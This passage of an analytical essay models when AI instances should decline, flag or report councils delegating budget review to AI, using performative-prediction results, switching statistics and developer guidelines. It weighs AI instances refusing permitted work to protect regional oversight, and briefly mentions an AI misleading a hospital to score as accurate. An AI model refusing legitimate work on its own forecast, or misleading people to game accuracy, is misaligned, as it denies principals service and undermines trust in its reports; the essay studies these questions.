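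These figures describe clicks on a search page. To estimate power over a whole business, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a shopping site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two results. They assume that the site would lose about 53% of those clicks if it were demoted, a little less than the 66% they measured for the top result. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. A firm needs both a large market share and a strong effect on each user to have this much power.

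The participants were people the researchers could reach personally or by email, so the percentages may not hold for everyone. The changes were small enough that people in an initial test didn't seem to notice them. But a council will notice that its AI has declined to review the budget, and can start looking for an alternative the same day.

### When refused councils go elsewhere

Suppose 80 councils want to delegate, and one provider serves 40 of them. Its instances decline all 40, while the other 40 councils use providers that help. If 70% of the refused councils switch providers, 28 of them still delegate, which brings the total to 68, and oversight fails. If only 30% switch, 12 still delegate, which brings the total to 52, and oversight survives. The provider's performative power is 0.12 in the first case and 0.28 in the second.

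The dividing line is reached when 50% of the 40 refused councils go elsewhere, because exactly 60 councils then delegate. A provider that served all 80 could have up to 75% of them go elsewhere. The provider also needs a margin for chance, because if each refused council independently has a 50% chance of going elsewhere, oversight survives only about 56% of the time. For oversight to survive 98% of the time, that chance has to be about 35% or lower.

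The provider's instances started from the forecast that oversight will fail. If the provider has a lot of power, their refusal saves oversight and makes the forecast false, but if it has little, refusing achieves little and the forecast stays true. The forecast is therefore most reliable when acting on it is least useful. Low power also limits steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can lower a firm's average loss by at most 4LP compared with ordinary training, where L measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data and P is the firm's power.

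In their model of competition, people will change their behaviour to keep a service only if the cost of changing is no more than the service's advantage over their best alternative. If that advantage is Δγ, the firm's power P is at most 2LΔγ, where L is now the largest change in behaviour per unit of cost. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power in the model falls to zero, much as price competition between two identical sellers can eliminate their profits.

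An AI provider may sometimes achieve more by attaching a condition to its help than by refusing outright. Suppose delegating reviews to the provider is worth 1 unit to a council, delegating them to a rival is worth 0.7, and using only human reviewers is worth 0. If the provider refuses, the council delegates to the rival. If the provider instead requires the council to keep two trained reviewers, and this lowers the value of delegating to 0.8, the council accepts because the rival still offers less. If the condition lowers the value to 0.6, the council goes to the rival. A flat refusal prevents delegation only if every rival's service is worth less to the council than having people do the work.

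### How readily organisations switch

Recent business surveys suggest that many organisations could easily switch AI providers, and large companies often have several already. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, 81% of chief information officers said they were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% a year earlier. Okta, which sells login software, found that most of its enterprise customers were using more than one AI platform by June 2026. In a survey by the software company Dataiku, 55% of chief information officers had switched language models at least once.

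Market shares have also moved quickly. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports that 44% of large companies were using Anthropic's models in production, after the biggest gain of any leading lab since May 2025. One reason is that switching can be technically simple. According to the trade publication VKTR, companies often reach a model through a standard connection, so they may only need to adjust some settings to change providers.

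None of these surveys measured what people do after a refusal. In Dataiku's survey, cost was the main reason for switching. Organizations that use several models do not necessarily move a particular task between them, and purchasing rules may slow a city council more than a large company. The Defense Department took more than six months to move most of its classified work, even with a strong motive and a large budget. Still, a council that already pays for three models could move its budget review to another one with little effort, so developers should not assume that only 30% of refused councils would go elsewhere.

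A council that switches providers after a refusal might be refused again, since different companies' models tend to make similar judgements. A developer could estimate how often this happens by giving the same ordinary request to several companies' models.

### "Someone else will do it"

If a council can easily take its budget review elsewhere, an AI might reason that it may as well help, since the review will happen anyway and refusing would only inconvenience the council and send the work to a competitor that may do it less carefully.

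This argument depends on how many councils would go elsewhere. If 70% would, refusing still keeps 12 councils from delegating. That doesn't help if oversight fails once a fixed number of councils delegate and the 68 that still do are enough to reach it. But suppose there is no such limit, and each delegation does 1.6 units of harm to the region and 1 unit of good to the council. Preventing 12 delegations then avoids a net 7.2 units of harm. If the other 28 councils each lose more than about 0.26 units by switching, refusing does more harm than good, even though every delegation is harmful on balance.

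The argument that declining is pointless because another provider will help can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two providers serve 40 councils each, and each must serve either every council that asks or none. If one declines, 70% of its councils move to the other, so 68 councils delegate and oversight fails. If both decline and no third provider exists, no council delegates. A provider that expects the other to help will see no point in declining, so if both expect this, both help and both forecasts come true. If each had expected the other to decline, those forecasts would also have come true, because each would have had a good reason to decline.

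In this example, one provider acting alone can prevent only 12 delegations, but the two together can prevent all 80. Hardt and colleagues similarly argue that competing firms regain the power of a monopoly if they collude, which competition law exists to prevent. But a public authority could get the same effect by setting one rule for all providers.

Some people would refuse to take part in a harm even if it were certain to happen without them. This is a strong reason to refuse when the task itself is wrong, as Anthropic considered domestic surveillance to be. It is much weaker for budget review, where the harm comes only from many delegations together. If refusing would not change the total or anyone's later decisions, there is little reason left to refuse.

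A refusal could change later decisions by signaling that the danger is serious. At 68 delegations, oversight would survive if the refusals persuaded 8 more councils to keep their reviewers. Refusals are more persuasive when the AI refuses selectively. Suppose a council thinks the danger is equally likely to be serious or slight. If the AI refuses 80% of the time when the danger is serious and 10% when it is slight, a refusal should raise the council's probability of serious danger from 50% to 89%. If the AI instead refuses 60% of the time when the danger is slight, the probability should rise only to 57%.

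An AI could state the same warning and then do the work, which would spare the council the trouble of switching providers. But councils may take a refusal more seriously, because it loses the provider business while a warning costs it almost nothing. Some other companies might follow the provider's example, and others might see a chance to win 40 customers. They might also conclude from the Defense Department's response to Anthropic that refusing is too expensive.

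## Forecasts and rules that hold up when people respond

A conditional forecast gives the outcome for each possible response, so people can often react to it without making it false. For example, the forecast "Oversight fails if more than 60 councils delegate" stays true when councils change their plans.

### One forecast for each response

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij prove when this works. Let F be the published forecast, A the response and Y the outcome. Suppose F affects Y only through A, and no hidden factor affects both A and Y. Then

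P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

The left side is the probability of each outcome, given the response, after the forecaster publishes F. The right side doesn't contain F, so the correct forecast for each response is the same whatever the forecaster publishes. Boeken and colleagues call this forecast-invariance. It guarantees a correct forecast even if people's response jumps at a threshold, a case the 1954 theorem doesn't cover.

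In one example, many infections are certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Officials impose distancing only if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, so no single forecast is right.

Now suppose the forecaster publishes two forecasts, 1 without distancing and 0 with it, and officials choose the option with the lower number. They impose distancing, few people fall ill, and the forecast for distancing is right. The forecast for doing nothing is also right, although nobody observes that outcome. Both forecasts would still have been correct if the officials had done nothing.

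By the theorem's converse, a causal diagram can't guarantee a correct forecast if the forecast can affect the outcome by some other path. The proof constructs a system with the same causal links in which a certain outcome distribution occurs only if the forecaster hasn't predicted it. In practice, the effects of such paths may be much milder, and Boeken and colleagues note that a correct forecast can exist without invariance.

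Conditional forecasts also simplify retraining. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of training can produce a conditional model that is both stable and optimal. The proof requires forecast-invariance and enough data, and every response must have some chance of following every forecast. Developers must also score only the divergence.

### Climate scenarios and interest-rate paths

Climate scientists already make forecasts that depend on what people do. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated warming by the end of the century under five emissions scenarios. Its best estimates ranged from 1.4°C above late-nineteenth-century levels with very low emissions to 4.4°C with very high ones. The panel did not say how likely each scenario was. If governments cut emissions because 4.4°C alarms them, they don't make that estimate wrong, because it applies only if emissions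 are very high.

The drawback is that anyone who wants to know how warm the world will actually get has to guess what governments will do. People may also mistake the worst scenario for a prediction, as critics did with the Imperial College team's worst epidemic curves.

Central banks forecast inflation and also set the interest rates that affect it. Suppose a bank with a 2% target assumes that rates will stay the same and forecasts 4% inflation. It will then raise rates, and the forecast will be wrong. Several central banks, including those of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, have instead published inflation forecasts together with the path of interest rates they expect to set.

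The bank's inflation forecast and its rate decision have to be consistent. Suppose inflation would be 4% with no rate rise, each point added to interest rates lowers inflation by half a point, and the bank raises rates by two points for every point that forecast inflation exceeds 2%. A forecast of 3% then leads to a rise of two points, which brings inflation to 3%. This forecast is a fixed point, and the bank can find it more easily than most forecasters could because it knows how it will respond to the forecast.

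When a central bank publishes the projected path of its interest rate, it also influences mortgage rates, because lenders set them partly by where they expect the bank's rate to go. Central banks generally want this effect, but it makes a forecast conditional only on today's interest rate incomplete. An AI developer is in a similar position when it forecasts the effects of a policy that instances of its own model will follow.

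### Where conditional forecasts fail

If only 45 councils delegate each year, nobody finds out whether oversight would have failed at 70. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct for the responses people might choose after reading them from forecasts that are also correct for responses nobody would choose. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can exploit this difference, as the AI did when it misled the hospital about extra care.

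Some Covid-19 forecasters avoided the problem by looking only a short time ahead, before new restrictions could have much effect. Anyone can check such a forecast soon afterwards. This approach is less suited to forecasting the loss of human oversight, which might take years and so give people plenty of time to respond.

Hidden factors are harder to detect. Suppose half of all regions have strong finances and half have weak ones. When most councils delegate, oversight fails in 40% of the strong regions and 80% of the weak ones. After a mild forecast, most councils in every region delegate, so oversight fails in 60% of regions. After an alarming forecast, the strong regions keep their reviewers and only the weak ones delegate, so the failure rate among regions where most councils delegate rises to 80%.

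The forecast "60% if most councils delegate" was right after the mild announcement but wrong after the alarming one, even though delegation did no more damage in any region after the alarming announcement than after the mild one. Separate forecasts for financially strong and weak regions would solve this, but only if the forecaster knew that finances mattered.

The list of possible responses can also be far too long. If each of 100 councils either delegates or doesn't, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Considering only how many councils delegate reduces these to 101 cases, but this works only if it doesn't matter which ones do. If the ten largest cities train most of the region's reviewers, 55 delegations could be harmless or disastrous depending on which of those cities are included, and the forecast might influence that.

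A forecast may also affect oversight without changing what the councils do. Reviewers who read that their profession is in danger might leave it while their councils still want to employ them. Oversight could then fail even though the number of delegating councils stayed at 45. In that case, the forecast would also have to be conditional on the number of working reviewers. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

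### The councils' forecast, rewritten

The forecast "Oversight fails if more than 60 councils delegate" is still of limited use to an AI instance, because it doesn't include how many councils will delegate after the instances act. A fuller forecast is conditional on the policy that all 80 instances follow and on how their councils respond. The examples below assume that the other 20 councils keep their reviewers and that all reviewers check as carefully as before.

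| Policy of all 80 instances | Response of their councils | Councils that delegate | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help without comment | All go ahead | 80 | Fails |
| Help, but flag the danger | 10% keep their reviewers | 72 | Fails |
| Help, but flag the danger | 30% keep their reviewers | 56 | Survives |
| Decline | 30% use another supplier | 24 | Survives |
| Decline | 90% use another supplier | 72 | Fails |

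Publishing this table doesn't make any row false, and an instance can use it to choose a policy without first predicting its own choice.

Anyone who wants a single probability still has to estimate how the councils will respond. Oversight continues after a flag if at least 25% of the 80 councils keep their reviewers. If the chance of that is 60%, the probability of failure after a flag is 40%. The 60% may change with the wording of the flag or with what else the councils have read, so this part of the forecast remains performative. Auditors can check this estimate separately by counting how many councils kept their reviewers after a flag.

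### Learning how people respond

To estimate that response, a developer needs records of past forecasts and of what people did after receiving them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when such records are enough. The method trains a second model to predict an outcome from facts about a person and the prediction made about them. If this works, developers can estimate what would happen under new predictions before deploying them.

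Past records are often not enough to tell how much a forecast affected the outcome, because the model calculated the forecast from facts that also affect the outcome. Suppose a council is short of x hours of staff time and the AI forecasts that the council will delegate x hours. The council then delegates x hours because of the shortage and another 0.5x because of the forecast. The records always show 1.5x hours delegated, which is also consistent with the shortage alone or the forecast alone causing all of it.

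For a council short of 10 hours, a new forecast of zero would actually lead to 10 hours of delegation. The explanation based only on the shortage predicts 15 hours, and the one based only on the forecast predicts none. More records of the same kind can't show which explanation is right. In a simulation of this problem, the second model attributed everything to the forecasts and did worse than a model that ignored them.

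Adding random noise to the forecasts solves the problem because similar councils then receive different forecasts. In the simulations, a little noise was enough when there was plenty of data. Labels with a cutoff also help, as in the Wisconsin study, but further from the cutoff the method works only if the label's effect adds to the effects of everything else without changing them.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also prove that using a complicated forecasting model can let analysts detect its influence on outcomes. Suppose the AI forecasts x + x² hours, and the analyst knows that the shortage itself has a straight-line effect. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the forecast. But if the shortage's effect might also be curved, the analyst can't draw that conclusion, and nobody is likely to know the exact shape of that effect for real councils.

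These simulations combined real census data with an invented response, so they show that the method can recover a response under the right conditions, but they don't measure how strong any real response is. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise developers to record every prediction and to change models gradually. In a simple version of their setting, ignoring the influence of predictions adds squared error equal to the square of that influence times the average squared change in the predictions. If the influence is 0.5, changing every prediction by 0.1 adds 0.0025, while changing every prediction by 0.4 adds 0.04.

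Their results also assume that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else, which isn't true of the councils. A developer would therefore do better to randomise whole regions.

Suppose there are 40 similar regions, and the developer introduces flags in ten of them each year, in random order. After the first year, the developer can compare the ten regions with flags to the 30 without. If the share of councils that delegate typically varies by ten percentage points between regions, this comparison measures the average effect of the flags to within about seven points, which is precise enough to distinguish a 10% response from a 30% response. Every region would get the flags within four years, which makes it easier to justify withholding them at first.

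Declining work at random would be harder to defend. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a similar example, in which regulation prevents a lender from setting interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment.

A staged rollout also has limits. Councils that think the flags are a trial may not change their staffing, just as Lucas's companies reacted differently to temporary and permanent tax credits. Four years may also be too short for oversight to fail anywhere, so the developer would learn how many councils delegate but not whether the limit is 60.

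### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

The table is useful only to people who know which policy the instances follow. If a developer publishes a fixed rule, such as flagging every plan to dismiss a council's last trained reviewer, only the councils' response is uncertain. If each instance judges case by case, the policy can change whenever the forecast does, because each instance's decision depends on its forecast, which depends on what it expects the other instances to decide.

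But councils can evade a known rule, for example by keeping one reviewer in name only. A rule can also become outdated. If the true limit fell from 60 to 50, every instance could follow the old rule while oversight failed. Instances using their own judgement might notice the change, although 80 copies might then all stop helping on the same day.

A fixed rule can adapt if the formula stays the same while the numbers in it change. For example, an instance could help only if fewer than 50 councils on a public register have delegated. The register would have to update after every request; otherwise, 80 instances that saw the same low number in the morning would all help. Councils would also have a reason to register early, before thinking carefully about whether they wanted the service. A public body could review the limit of 50 each year, on a date known in advance.

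Anthropic discusses this trade-off in its constitution for Claude. It considers rules more transparent, more predictable and harder to manipulate than judgement, but notes that they can lead to bad results in situations nobody foresaw. It generally prefers judgement, partly because training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping people.

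According to Anthropic, rules make most sense when errors are very costly, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A harm that occurs only past a threshold arguably meets all three conditions. Copies of an AI make the same mistake together, an instance can't see the other councils' requests, and councils may dismiss their reviewers early if they know this would persuade the AI to help. So there is a good case for a fixed rule here, even if judgement works better for most of what an AI does. The case is weaker for harms that grow steadily with each delegation, because an instance can judge those without predicting what other instances will do.

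### What developers tell their models

Anthropic asks Claude to treat its decisions as policies, and notes in Claude's constitution that copies with the same weights make highly correlated choices, so their mistakes compound. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It reasons that such attempts have usually needed many people's cooperation, so those people's ability to refuse was a check, which AI could remove. An elected council that buys a budget review isn't seizing power, but a human reviewer who can refuse to approve false accounts is the same kind of check, and delegating the review to AI could remove it.

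Anthropic says that when a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude "can voice its concerns" but should respect the user's wishes. This suggests that Claude should flag the danger and then help. The comparison is imperfect, because a bug fix mostly affects the person who asked for it, while a council's decision to delegate can affect the whole region.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Another is human agency,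 which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

OpenAI's updated Model Spec warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as that a model should warn people about a mistake but let them make it. The model should also support human oversight and flag its disagreements. However, OpenAI now lets users override the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, so a council might be able to turn off some of the warnings that protect its neighbours.

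According to Mowshowitz, the document's red lines are unchanged. The first, as written in the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), prohibits using models for critical and high-severity harms, such as crimes against humanity. Reviewing a budget is not one of these, so the instances would have to rely on the more general guidance. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The councils' case is difficult because helping respects each council's choice, but the combined result could leave residents less able to challenge how their money is spent.

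OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few". The statement is about access to AI, but it also suggests a reason to be cautious about refusals. If one company's 80 instances all decline, the company has in effect set the region's policy on budget review without any voter asking it to.

### Refusing or reporting

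An instance can flag the danger to its own council, but that council can't see the other 79 requests. The AI provider can see all of them if it serves all 80 councils, and a regional auditor could see them if providers reported them. The auditor could then arrange for exactly 60 councils to delegate and pay the other 20 to keep their reviewers.

Suppose, as before, that each delegation is worth 1 unit and a failure of oversight does 130 units of harm. If the instances help everyone and report the total, the region gains 60 units if the auditor succeeds and loses 50 if the auditor fails. If all the instances decline and no council goes elsewhere, the region gains nothing. Reporting is therefore better on average than all declining if the auditor has more than about a 45% chance of success. Declining at random in the best proportion yields about 49.5 units, so reporting is better than random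 declining only if the auditor's chance is above about 90%.

These comparisons favour refusal because they leave out the possibility that refused councils will use another supplier. If all the instances decline and 90% of the councils do so, 72 councils delegate, oversight fails, and the region loses 58 units. Helping and reporting would be better even if the auditor did nothing.

Reporting is also more attractive when the harm is slow. A region loses its reviewers' skills gradually after its councils delegate reviews, so an instance could do this year's review, report the request, and advise the council to keep its reviewers until the auditor has decided. Waiting would be much riskier if councils were about to dismiss their reviewers permanently.

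The reports should contain facts as well as forecasts. The auditor can add up 80 requests to take over budget review and combine them with requests to other providers, whereas forecasts from 80 copies provide little more evidence than a forecast from one. The provider could report its total number of requests without naming any council.

An instance should not contact the auditor without its council's knowledge. For now, Anthropic tells Claude essentially to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing. Providers and public authorities would therefore have to agree on a reporting system in advance and tell councils about it. Some councils might switch to a provider that didn't report, so the system would work best if it covered every provider. Publishing the total would also let residents and council members see it, which would help if the authority receiving the reports would itself benefit from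 weaker oversight.
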